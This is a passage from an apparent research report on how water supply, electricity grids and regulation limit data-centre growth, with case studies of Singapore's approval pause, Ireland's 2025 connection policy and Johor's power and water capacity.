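Expanding a water system costs little compared with building the data centre. Han and colleagues estimate the cost at $10–40 million for each million gallons (3.8 million litres) of daily capacity, or $25–100 million for the 100 MW site with towers. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, the site costs $3.8 billion, so the water works would add less than 3%. Time is the bigger obstacle. The Indiana supply should be complete in 2031, about six years after work on it started, and finding and developing a new source can take 20 years.

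Cooling with reclaimed water can reduce demand on the drinking-water supply. Undark reports that Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly cool with treated municipal wastewater. Reclaimed water needs its own pipes, and if it is saltier than tap water, the tower must drain more often. If *n*, the number of times the tower concentrates its water, falls from 4 to 2, intake rises by half. Because the water evaporates, a town that relies on returning its wastewater to a river loses that flow. Reclaimed water helps most near the coast, where it would otherwise run into the sea.

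### Is the concern exaggerated?

Andy Masley's *The AI water issue is fake* is the best-known argument that AI's water use is not a serious problem. By his figures, quoted in Willison (2025), American data centres used 760 to 950 million litres of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national consumption. That is about three times the on-site withdrawal Han and colleagues estimate for 2024, so he did not choose a low number. He also found that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* overstated the relative water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile by a factor of about a thousand. Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, told Axios, in *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026), that projected demand was "not eyebrow-raising" and that people often raise water as a substitute for wider worries about the industry.

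Industry groups compare data centres' water use with that of golf courses, and other writers compare it with that of hamburgers, which take more than 1,500 litres each to produce. Han and colleagues object that these comparisons mix different kinds of water. About 98% of the water behind meat and dairy goes into growing animal feed, and most of that is rain. American golf courses take only 7–9% of their water from municipal supplies, whereas large data centres take most of theirs from the drinking-water system, in weeks when other demand is also high. This is a good objection to the comparisons, but data centres still use only a small share of national water.

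Data centres can use a large share of local water. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 29% of the city's water in 2021, as Zhang and colleagues note. Masley accepts that individual data centres can strain local systems, and Porter cautions that national totals can hide local effects. Masley's and Porter's figures can reassure someone who feels guilty about using a chatbot, but they are of little use to a water manager deciding on a connection, who needs to know the peak-day request and the waterworks' spare capacity.

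### When water stops a project

In 2025 a developer asked Newton County, Georgia, for about 23 million litres of water a day, more than the county's existing system could supply. Google dropped a project in Chile after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change would affect the aquifer. In Virginia, a plan to increase a data centre's water use from 8 to 30 million litres a day may have to wait for a new water source.

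Limited water supply may be part of the reason most data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, run mainly on dry coolers. On their peak day in 2024, the county's data centres withdrew only 41 million litres for about 4,000 MW of IT load. Han and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 76 to 189 million litres if all had used evaporative cooling, when the utility had less than 114 million to spare. Dry coolers save water but draw more electricity from the grid on hot afternoons.

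Water alone therefore seldom stops a developer who will use dry coolers and can get the extra power. It can stop a project where the grid is also full, where the servers need cool water in a hot climate, or where a court or government refuses permission. Refusals may become more common. Virginia lawmakers moved in June 2026 to restrict the most water-intensive cooling. A Gallup poll in May found that about 70% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community, with water and energy equally prominent among their reasons.

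Two thirds of the American data centres built or in development since 2022 were in areas of high water stress, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Cooley and Shimabuku, which suggests that water has so far mattered less than power in choosing sites. A study by the consultancy E3, cited by Han and colleagues, projects that water will matter more within five years. Racks that accept 45 °C water should make dry sites easier to use, although older servers and air-cooled equipment will need cooler water for years. Dublin is cool enough for dry coolers to work almost all year at little cost. In Johor, a site full of older servers would need chillers or cooling towers every day, and officials there screen applications for water use as well as power use.

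## What happened when Singapore paused new data centres?

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, three years before ChatGPT set off the current AI boom. The island has little land, burns imported gas for most of its electricity and has promised to cut its carbon emissions. Data centres were growing faster than the government thought it could accommodate. Since 2022 the government has approved a few projects in competitive rounds. Water has mattered less than land and energy, because Singapore supplies its data centres mostly with reclaimed water, according to Fu (2026), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Data Centres' Use of Fresh Water*.

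### Why approvals stopped

*Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (Chan, 2021), the trade minister's answer to a parliamentary question (PQ), gave the figures behind the pause. Over the previous five years, the government had approved 14 data centres on state-owned industrial land, with a total IT capacity of 768 MW. In the five years before that, it had approved 12, with 307 MW. The number of sites hardly changed, but their average capacity more than doubled, from 26 MW to 55 MW.

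Electricity use was rising too. Data centres used 2.75 TWh in 2019, or 5.3% of Singapore's consumption, and 3.40 TWh in 2020, about 7%, according to the communications ministry (MCI, 2021). More growth was already on the way. The average draw in 2020 was about 390 MW, while Gan (2022), in *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, put the IT capacity of the 70-odd working sites at about 1,000 MW. If all of that capacity ran at full load all year, the computers alone would use 8.8 TWh, equal to 18% of the country's 2020 consumption.

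The government paused new data centres by no longer releasing State land for them and halting their development on existing State land, so it did not need to change the rules for grid connections. It told the industry in 2019 and then spent more than two years on a review. In January 2022 Gan, who had succeeded Chan, announced the end of the review and said Singapore still welcomed data centres but would be "more selective".

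### Two calls for applications

The pause ended in July 2022 with a pilot "call for application". The state's investment agency, EDB, ran it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media (EDB, 2022). A year later the agencies split about 80 MW between Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months (EDB, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of Pilot Data Centre*, 2023).

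In May 2024 the government published a Green Data Centre Roadmap, which offered at least 300 MW of new capacity over the next few years and another 200 MW for operators who use green energy (EDB, *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*). Existing data centres had 1.4 GW. Gan (2025) said in *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* that the expansion was in line with projections that national emissions would peak in 2028.

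The next call opened only in December 2025, and the awards followed on 21 August 2026, 37 months after the pilot awards. Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres each provisionally received 50 MW.

| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Awarded | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity | about 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Proposals | more than 20 | more than 20 |
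| Winners | 4 | 4 |
| Highest PUE allowed, at full IT load | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | a plan to decarbonise | at least 50% |

The four winners have promised to run more than half their capacity on green energy, and all will build on Jurong Island, an island of refineries and chemical plants. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of Second Data Centre* (2026) says the agencies will review the need for another call in 18 to 24 months, which means 2028.

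### Rationing by merit

Singapore ranks data-centre projects by what they offer the country, whereas American utilities use deposits and deadlines to screen out speculators. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) lists strategic, economic and sustainability criteria. Under the strategic criteria, applicants must explain how their project would strengthen Singapore as a hub for AI and international connections. The economic criteria cover planned spending and extras such as research partnerships and training, and the sustainability criteria cover efficient buildings, efficient servers and green energy. Officials judge all three together, without published weights. In effect, applicants compete for scarce permits by offering research, local spending and green energy instead of cash.

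That suits large companies already operating in Singapore. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reported that all four winners of the second call run data centres there. Digital Realty has three with a combined 84 MW, so its award adds 60% to its capacity. All four are also colocation companies, which rent space and power to tenants, and a building that houses many networks and businesses fits the strategic heading well. A developer who wanted a cheap hall for one overseas customer to train models in would have little to offer under any of the three headings.

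The pilot was a little more open to newcomers. GDS's 20 MW award went ahead under DayOne, its former international arm, which had never built in Singapore. Companies can also apply outside the calls for applications, through a Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme for projects with "transformative and outsized" benefits.

The efficiency rules also favour new AI equipment. Using ordinary chillers for the whole IT load would bring a site's PUE to about 1.25 before counting fans and pumps. Better chillers leave some room, but in a tropical climate it is easier to comply by filling the building with racks that accept warm water, which are mostly the latest AI systems. EDB says liquid cooling can cut a data centre's energy use by more than 30% compared with air cooling. That is possible only if the air-cooled site is inefficient to begin with, since a site with a PUE of 1.4 would save 29% by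 eliminating all its overhead.

PUE also doesn't measure waste inside the servers, which use 80% of the electricity at a PUE of 1.25. The second call therefore requires equipment that meets a new national standard. According to IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap*, the standard is meant to cut IT equipment's energy use by at least 30%, partly by running the equipment warmer.

### Land, gas and power from abroad

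The planned data-centre park on Jurong Island shows how scarce land is in Singapore. It will have about 20 hectares and up to 700 MW, according to EDB's *Jurong Island marks 25 years with new low-carbon partnerships*. DayOne's 20 MW building has about 40,000 square metres of floor, as News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* reported. At that density, 700 MW would need 1.4 million square metres of floor, seven times the area of the plot, so the park will need tall buildings, much denser racks, or both. Keppel is building a 25 MW floating data centre, due to open in 2028, and customers had taken all its space by June 2026, according to Young (2026) in *Keppel eyes constrained markets as next frontier of data centre growth*.

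Clean electricity is even scarcer. Energy minister Tan (2026) estimates in *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Energy and Science & Technology* that solar panels will supply at most about 10% of Singapore's future demand. Gas will remain the main source of electricity, and the government is building a second terminal for liquefied gas, due by 2030. Power generation already produces 40% of the country's carbon emissions. Singapore can therefore supply more data centres by burning more gas, but its climate targets are the main obstacle.

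The government is counting mainly on imported electricity to ease the power constraint. It wants about 6 GW of low-carbon power from abroad by 2035, roughly a third of demand. By October 2025 it had given conditional approval to 11 projects totalling 8.35 GW, more than the target, according to MTI's *Low-Carbon Electricity Import*. In August 2026 the energy regulator, EMA (2026), added 900 MW of solar and battery power from Johor, where the new data centres will also need electricity. Yet in September 2026 Singapore was importing "only a very small amount of electricity", according to Tan's (2026) *Written reply to PQ on Assessing risk of Simultaneously Low Solar Generation*.

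The Indonesian projects face several obstacles between approval and the building of a cable. Exporters have to renew their permits every five years, and the government can withdraw a permit or cut the quota if exports cause shortages at home, but banks want 20 to 25 years of secure income before they lend for a solar farm. In March, according to The Star's *‘Should have started by now’* (2026), none of the farms had made significant progress on construction, although they were supposed to start exporting by early 2028. A senior Indonesian energy official said there was still no deal on what Indonesia would gain. That same month Gan (2026), in *Written reply to PQ on approval process and project realisation timelines*, told Parliament that import projects could start by the end of the decade if their developers met the remaining conditions within one or two years.

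Singapore plans to keep enough gas plants to replace the imported power even after the cables arrive. The imports would cut emissions and save fuel, but the country would still need its own capacity ready for peak demand.

This explains the unusual list of eligible energy sources in the second call, which includes biomethane, low-carbon ammonia, low-carbon hydrogen, fuel cells that capture their carbon, and solar panels on buildings, but not imported electricity. An operator has to bring new clean supply to the island instead of claiming a share of the electricity from someone else's cable. Biomethane is the easiest candidate because it can use existing gas equipment, but Singapore's trial scheme for it covers only up to 300 MW. If the 200 MW is IT load, the four sites would draw about 250 MW at full power with a PUE of 1.25. Supplying half of that with biomethane would take 125 MW, about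 two fifths of the scheme's limit.

Five months before the awards, Tan told Parliament that low-carbon options other than solar and imports were not yet ready for use at scale, but the winners have promised to use those other options.

### How much capacity is this?

Singapore released 280 MW through the two calls together in the seven years after the pause began, an average of 40 MW a year. Before the pause, it approved more than 150 MW a year.

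Singapore's data-centre capacity kept rising despite the pause, from about 1 GW in 2021 to 1.4 GW in May 2024, presumably because companies were finishing and filling sites that the government had approved before 2019. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Growth then seems to have stalled, as the digital ministry still put the total at just over 1.4 GW in February 2026 (MDDI, 2026). The halt to approvals took about five years to show up in the capacity figures, and the recovery is also slow. DayOne broke ground on its pilot site in July 2025, two years after the award, and Equinix expects to open its pilot site by the end of 2026.

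Epoch AI estimates that a single campus in Johor, at Nusajaya, has 473 MW of IT power, more than twice the 200 MW in Singapore's second call and 1.7 times both calls combined. The gap in compute is narrower, since Singapore's new sites will open later and can install newer chips. If filled with Rubin racks, 200 MW would hold roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 580,000 at the Johor campus. The four winners will probably use a good part of their space for ordinary cloud and business servers, so Singapore's real figure should be well below 500,000.

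Singapore could still add a lot of data-centre capacity. The Jurong Island park, if fully built, would increase the country's capacity by half, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told Parliament in March 2026 that there is no fixed national ceiling.

### What the pause achieved and what it cost

The government wanted growth that fits its climate commitments, with "quality, not quantity", as Chan put it. By that standard the calls have worked fairly well so far. More than 20 companies or groups competed in each round, the second round had much stricter conditions, and its winners offered more than the minimum. w.media's *Why Singapore is building data centers on Jurong Island* describes the 50% rule as "an incredibly high standard" that no other country without abundant renewables has made national policy.

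It is less clear how much of this the pause itself produced. According to the government, Singapore's data centres already had a PUE 5–10% better than the Asia-Pacific average in 2021. When an MP asked what breakthroughs had come out of the three years, MCI (2024) cited a standard for running data centres at higher temperatures in the tropics and liquid cooling that the pilot's winners had promised to install, but it named no local invention in use at scale.

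The older sites may matter more for energy than the new ones. Lowering PUE by 0.1 across 1.4 GW of IT load would save up to 140 MW, more than the four pilot sites will draw. In September 2026 the government introduced a Digital Infrastructure Bill that creates licences covering data centres' environmental performance. Licensed operators will have to meet a PUE limit that officials have not yet set, according to Singapore Law Watch. Digital Realty has asked for a transition period. Two of its three Singapore sites have a PUE close to 1.3, and the third, which opened in 2011, is above that. The new rules also make operators' clean-energy pledges binding, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*, so breaking the promises about hydrogen and biomethane may become expensive.

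Critics mostly focus on what Singapore lost. Within a day of the roadmap's release, BMI judged in *Singapore Green Data Centre Roadmap Unlikely To Preserve Its Leadership* (2024) that 300 MW would not be enough to keep the country ahead. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons observe in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators* that the shortage has helped Malaysia and other neighbours. Much of the investment did move to Johor. The lawyers also warn investors that green-energy and research commitments are now central to any data-centre deal in Singapore.

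The government had said it did not want the bulk business, so losing it was not really a failure. The delay is harder to defend, because the agencies themselves had promised more capacity, partly for AI, by early 2025 at the latest. They did not award it until August 2026, and nobody has started building on the sites.

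## What has Ireland required of data centres since Dublin's grid filled up?

Singapore's government paused approvals when data centres used about 5% of the country's electricity. In Ireland they used 14% by 2021, when the energy regulator tightened the conditions for connecting new ones. Their share has risen every year since. In 2025 they used 7.66 TWh, or 23% of all metered electricity, compared with 28% for homes, according to the latest figures from the Central Statistics Office (CSO), published in July 2026.

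| Year | Data centres (TWh) | Growth on the year before | All other customers (TWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.24 | | 23.4 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1.48 | 20% | 23.9 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1.76 | 19% | 24.0 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2.18 | 24% | 24.5 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2.49 | 14% | 24.0 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3.03 | 22% | 24.0 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.01 | 32% | 24.5 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.27 | 31% | 24.6 | 18% |
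| 2023 | 6.34 | 20% | 24.2 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 10% | 24.9 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 10% | 25.3 | 23% |

Data centres account for about three quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use since 2015, because all other use rose by only 8% in those ten years. In 2025 they drew about 875 MW on average, roughly twice the likely draw of the Johor campus at Nusajaya. Their demand hardly changes with the seasons, while household demand peaks in winter.

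Irish meter records do not label data centres, so the Central Statistics Office (CSO) identifies them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking what the largest electricity customers do. Its figures combine all kinds of computing, from email to AI.

### The halt around Dublin

The regulator says 97% of Irish data centres are in Dublin, as the law firm Matheson notes in *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). Electricity supply in Dublin and neighbouring Meath barely meets demand from existing homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups seek High Court review of fossil-fuel allowances for data centres* (2026).

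In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed EirGrid, the state company that runs the high-voltage grid, and ESB Networks, which runs the local one, to offer data centres connections only when consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider the site's location, whether it would bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut its demand on request. The CRU held that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but the law firm William Fry, in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, judges that criteria this strict amounted to one in practice. Researchers at University College Cork date the Dublin halt from 2020, in seminar slides published by the economic research institute ESRI (2026). EirGrid indicated in early 2022 that it did not expect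 to connect new data centres around Dublin until about 2028.

The halt did not affect existing contracts, and data centres with contracts kept filling up. Their consumption rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025. In Singapore, too, capacity kept growing for about five years after approvals stopped. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast, based only on demand already under contract, that Irish data centres will use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand. The forecast for 2025 was 9.4 TWh, well above the 7.66 TWh the CSO counted, so either the two organisations measure different things or sites are filling more slowly than EirGrid expected. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee heard a newer projection that data centres' share of national demand would reach about 35% by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

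### What the December 2025 decision requires

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 direction with a policy on how new data centres can get a connection. Anyone who applied before that date stays under the earlier rules. The new conditions depend on a site's *maximum import capacity*, the Irish term for its maximum demand, given in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, these are close to megawatts.

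Sites below 1 MVA are exempt from the policy, although the grid companies still look at their location. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA must have their own generator behind the meter, large enough to cover their full import capacity. From 10 MVA, the developer must provide *dispatchable* generation or storage, meaning plant that can run when the grid operator needs it, on the site or nearby. The plant has its own meter and grid connection and sells into the wholesale market, while the data centre buys its electricity from the grid and pays network charges.

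Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains the details that matter most to a developer:

- "Nearby" means electrically close, ideally connected at the same point on the network. Several data centres may be able to share one plant.
- Only *de-rated* capacity counts. The market operator marks each type of plant down for the chance that it will be unavailable when supply is tight.
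- The data centre may not start up, or increase its draw, until enough of the plant is running to match.
- If the plant later proves unreliable, the grid companies will reduce the data centre's import capacity.

Every site of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable electricity generated in the Republic of Ireland. Wind and solar farms that have had state support contracts do not count. The developer must show a credible plan when applying, and has six years from the day the site is switched on to comply. If the site misses the target, the grid companies can reduce its capacity or make its connection non-firm.

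The 2021 approach treated Dublin as one constrained region. Under the new policy, the grid companies assess each site's location on the network and must regularly publish where there is room. They can still refuse an applicant, which ends the application. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) noted pressure around Galway, Limerick, Cork and Waterford as well as Dublin, so building outside the capital does not guarantee a connection.

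### A 100 MW applicant

Suppose a developer applies for 100 MW, and that gas plant counts at 90% of its rated output, batteries that run for a few hours at 50% and wind at 10%. These de-rating percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are in the tables for the latest capacity auction. Suppose also that the data centre draws 70% of its maximum on average, and that a wind farm produces 30% of its maximum output over a year.

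| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant needed | 100 MW ÷ 0.9 | 111 MW |
| Or batteries needed | 100 MW ÷ 0.5 | 200 MW |
| Data centre's yearly consumption | 100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 | 0.61 TWh |
| New renewable electricity needed | 80% of 0.61 TWh | 0.49 TWh |
| Wind farms to produce it | 0.49 TWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.3) | 187 MW |

The developer can count some of the wind towards the dispatchable plant. Arthur Cox describes an allowance of up to 80% of the renewable match, after de-rating. If that means 80% of the wind capacity, de-rated to a tenth, the credit is 187 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 15 MW, and the gas plant shrinks from 111 to 94 MW. The credit is small because de-rating counts only what wind can supply on a still winter evening. It may also come too late, since the wind farms have six years to be built and the data centre cannot start without its dispatchable plant.

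The cost of a gas plant is probably a minor obstacle. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, a site with a 100 MW connection and a PUE of 1.4 would cost about $2.7 billion. If gas plant costs $2 million a megawatt, 111 MW would add $220 million, or 8%, and the plant would earn some of that back by selling electricity. But the CRU has made it harder to borrow against the plant's earnings, because the plant can bid only for one-year contracts in the capacity market, which pays power stations to be available. Matheson gives ten years as the standard for new capacity.

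The approvals are a bigger problem. The developer needs a connection for the data centre, another for the plant, planning permission for both, contracts with new wind farms and, if the plant burns gas, a gas connection. A delay to the plant or its connections also delays the chips. If the generating units that are ready count for only 50 MW, the data centre can draw only 50 MW, which supports an IT load of about 36 MW at a PUE of 1.4.

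In April 2026, EirGrid recommended another condition for data centres, a change to the grid code's rules on riding through network faults. It had found that most Irish data centres respond to a fault at the same time, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Seeks Further Representations on Data Centre Fault Ride Through Rules* (2026). Northern Virginia has the same problem. The CRU has asked for further comments on the change.

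### Gas on the coldest day

Gas is the obvious fuel for the plant the CRU demands, and large users were already asking for it before the decision. By August 2025 Gas Networks Ireland, which runs the pipes, had 17 applications from very large users. The law firm Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026) puts their combined peak demand at 5,466 MW of gas, measured by heat content, which is as much as six 500 MW power stations would use. Ten of the applicants, with just under half of that demand, had planning permission. The press has reported all 17 as data centres, but Philip Lee calls them industrial customers, which in practice means data centres or power stations.

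Gas Networks Ireland modelled what would happen if all 17 had firm connections and found that there would be enough gas on the peak day of an average winter. In cold that comes once in 50 years, however, the system would be 9% short by 2033, or 18% on more cautious assumptions, unless more gas import capacity were built. The company cannot refuse a customer because of a possible future shortage, since Irish law guarantees access to the network.

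In June 2026 the CRU proposed a way round this. New users whose peak gas demand exceeds 50 MW would have to accept an *interruptible* connection, which lets the gas company cut their supply when the system is close to its limit. In return they would pay a lower network tariff. Gas power stations that sell into the wholesale market would be exempt, because cutting them off would turn a gas shortage into an electricity shortage. The CRU rejected a moratorium on new connections because it thought this would hold back the flexible gas plants the grid needs and discourage foreign investment.

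Most of the argument was about the discount. On 7 September 2026 The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) equated the demand of the 17 sites with that of 2.6 million homes. The same day Ciarán Ahern, climate spokesperson for the opposition Labour Party, repeated his call for a moratorium. His *Time to pull the plug on Government’s data centre free-for-all* (2026) objected that some of the world's richest companies would get cheaper gas while households struggled with their bills. The CRU replied that it was protecting gas supplies and favouring nobody. Three weeks later it told a parliamentary committee that it had ruled out reduced gas prices, Ní Aodha's *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* (2026) reported. The CRU may have dropped the discount, or it may only have meant that the discount was for using the pipes and never applied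 to the gas itself. The consultation closed in August, and the CRU had not yet made its decision in September.

A discount for a less reliable supply is reasonable in principle, and the CRU said it would reflect the probability of interruption. But Rory Monaghan, an energy engineer at the University of Galway quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Proposed change to way data centres pay for gas*, expects interrupted data centres to burn oil instead. Lawyers at Philip Lee are more hopeful because operators can postpone AI training runs or move work to other countries, and because cooling takes less power in cold weather.

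### The High Court case

Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth want the High Court to overturn the December decision. They argue that it breaks Ireland's climate act and the EU's energy efficiency directive, because new data centres would add emissions and commit the country to gas for decades. Irish law sets carbon budgets, which cap total emissions over five-year periods, and emissions ceilings for each sector. The Climate Litigation Database's *Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland, and ClientEarth* summarises their claim that the CRU's approach contradicts both.

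Over the six-year allowance, the 100 MW data centre would use about 3.7 TWh. If it bought no new renewable electricity in that time and gas plants met the extra demand at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 1.5 million tonnes. Even after that, the 80% renewable match would be counted over a year, so gas would still supply most of the data centre's power on still days. In The Irish Times (2026), Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, welcomed the 80% rule as a step change but accepted that the six years could mean a lot of fossil fuel use in the short term.

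The court allowed the case to proceed in April 2026, and the hearing began on 17 November. The next day the CRU's lawyers denied any breach and told the court that the regulator's primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin politician, had already argued in *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable* that decisions shaping emissions for decades fall under the climate act whatever the regulator's main task is. She relies on the Supreme Court's ruling in *Coolglass*, a wind-farm case about how far the act binds public bodies.

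The database lists the case as pending. A defeat for the CRU could again leave new applicants without a clear route to a connection. Climate arguments already affect planning decisions on individual projects. *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that an American company lost its planning permission for a site in Mayo, on the west coast, on climate grounds in September 2026. The company had chosen the site because of the shortage of electricity around Dublin.

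### Investment, bills and emissions

Developers complain that waiting for a connection drives investment away from Ireland. Pure DC and AVK have announced a privately powered 110 MW campus in Dublin, designed to depend less on delayed grid connections, according to Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules*. The energy researcher Paul Deane says in Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid* that companies are now building in countries with plenty of spare electricity capacity. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons think the new rules make Irish projects more complex, and one of them, Zara West, expects the court case to add uncertainty.

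Some who share this complaint blame the state's planning more than the data centres. The Irish Examiner opinion article *Data centres aren't the risk* argues that Ireland has an infrastructure problem and that large gas users help pay the network's fixed costs. It also notes that the risk of winter shortfalls has fallen, although EirGrid still warned in February 2026 of a potentially challenging period up to 2028.

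There is little evidence that investors are leaving Ireland. In late 2025, the electricity and gas network companies surveyed the market and found potential demand for another 5.8 GW, nearly as much as the country's record winter peak. Such surveys, like connection queues, overstate what developers will build, but the figure would not be this high if developers had given up on the country.

Critics of the expansion worry about who pays. Members of parliament asked the CRU whether it was fair that households pay twice as much per unit of electricity as data centres. A bulk customer would normally pay less, because it takes power at high voltage and uses less of the local network, so the gap alone does not prove a subsidy. In May 2026 the CRU's chair said households do not bear a disproportionate share of the costs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a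 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*. But the CRU had only just begun a review of network tariffs, which should give a better answer.

The critics' argument on emissions is stronger. The government's Climate Change Advisory Council found that growth in data centres has offset gains from new wind and solar power. Ireland added 0.8 GW of wind and solar in 2025, less than half of the 2 GW a year that its targets require, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Data centres snap up new renewable energy capacity*. The Cork researchers point out that the carbon budgets are cumulative, so if electricity emits more, transport, heating and industry must cut more.

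### Does the rule remove the limit?

The December policy does most to address the shortage of power stations at peak demand, because every sizeable new data centre has to provide its own capacity. It also reduces the load on the power lines a little, because a plant connected at the same point as the data centre can supply it locally. But if the plant breaks down or is not scheduled to run in the market, the full 100 MW has to come over the lines from elsewhere. This is why the grid companies can still refuse sites in districts where the grid is full, and they will probably refuse many in Dublin until new lines are ready.

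Much of the remaining pressure moves to the gas network. Generating 100 MW from gas engines that are 45% efficient takes about 220 MW of gas, more than four times the CRU's threshold for interruptible supply. But the December policy requires a plant of this size to sell into the wholesale market, and the June proposal exempts plants that do. A data centre just under 10 MW would need only about 22 MW of gas, which is below the threshold. A developer who followed the electricity rules would therefore seem to avoid mandatory gas interruptions, which would fall mainly on private plants outside the market. Each compliant 100 MW project could still add about 220 MW of gas demand on the coldest, stillest day of the winter, and batteries would not last through a long cold spell.

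The renewable condition will also limit data centres, but later. Hannah Daly, professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, told parliament's AI committee in June 2026 to consider the scale of the 5.8 GW carefully. According to the working paper she presented, quoted in The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026), the figure comes from talking to the industry and is not a forecast. If developers built all 5.8 GW and ran it at 70% of capacity, the data centres would use about 36 TWh of electricity a year, more than all of Ireland used in 2025. Matching 80% of that would take nearly 11 GW of new wind farms. Building them would take more than thirteen years at the 2025 rate and leave no new wind power for electric cars, heat pumps or replacing the gas that Ireland burns now.

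## How near is Johor to its power and water limits?

Data centres use about 7% of the electricity in Peninsular Malaysia, whose grid supplies Johor. Ireland tightened its connection rules when data centres used 14% of the country's electricity. Johor is still approving new ones, and Singapore's pause on data centres helped Johor become the fastest-growing hub in Southeast Asia. Published figures for Malaysian data centres range from 0.4 GW to 23.5 GW, mostly because they count different things, so headlines are a poor guide to how much room Johor has left.

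| Figure | Where | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 GW | Malaysia | December 2024 | Power drawn |
| 0.86–1 GW | Malaysia | End of 2025 | Operating capacity |
| 1.1 GW | Johor | 2026 | Operating IT capacity |
| 1.4 GW | Malaysia | August 2026 | Power drawn |
| 2.3 GW | Malaysia | August 2026 | Contracted maximum demand, apparently of connected sites only |
| 3.8 GW | Johor | June 2026 | Maximum demand, most of it not yet drawn |
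| 5.9 GW | Malaysia, 38 projects | December 2024 | Maximum demand in signed supply agreements |
| 7 GW | Johor | July 2026 | Operating, under construction and planned |
| 8.4 GW | Malaysia | Forecast for 2030 | Maximum demand |
| 8.5 GW | Johor | August 2026 | Pipeline |
| 11 GW | Malaysia | December 2024 | Applications for power |
| 12.3 GW | Malaysia | August 2026 | Approved power supply |
| 23.5 GW | Malaysia, 117 sites | November 2026 | Maximum demand, stage of the projects unclear |

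### What the capacity figures count

Metered electricity use gives the smallest and most reliable numbers. Malaysian data centres drew 405 MW in December 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). For the same month, The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) reports a minister's figure of 434.5 MW, based on data from the national utility, Tenaga Nasional. By August 2026 the draw had more than tripled to 1,374 MW, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026).

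The data centres had contracts for 2,346 MW that August, so they were using 58.5% of what they had reserved. That total probably leaves out projects that Tenaga Nasional has yet to connect, because 38 projects had signed agreements for 5.9 GW twenty months earlier.

AMRO puts Malaysia's operating capacity at 0.86–1 GW at the end of 2025 and expects 3–4 GW by 2029. In its 2026 atlas, quoted by TechRepublic, the property consultancy Knight Frank counts 1,110 MW of IT capacity in Johor alone, almost as much as the 1,118 MW it counts in Singapore. Singapore's government counts 1.4 GW there. If Epoch AI is right that the Nusajaya campus has reached 473 MW, it has more than 40% of Knight Frank's total for Johor.

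Estimates of future capacity vary much more. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), JLL, another property consultancy, expects Johor's capacity to grow eightfold to 7,000 MW, which implies about 875 MW today. Knight Frank puts the pipeline at 8,542 MW. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie reports in *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035* that data centres' maximum demand in Johor has reached 3.8 GW. The whole state uses only 2.6 GW, so most of the 3.8 GW must be power that data centres have reserved but do not yet draw.

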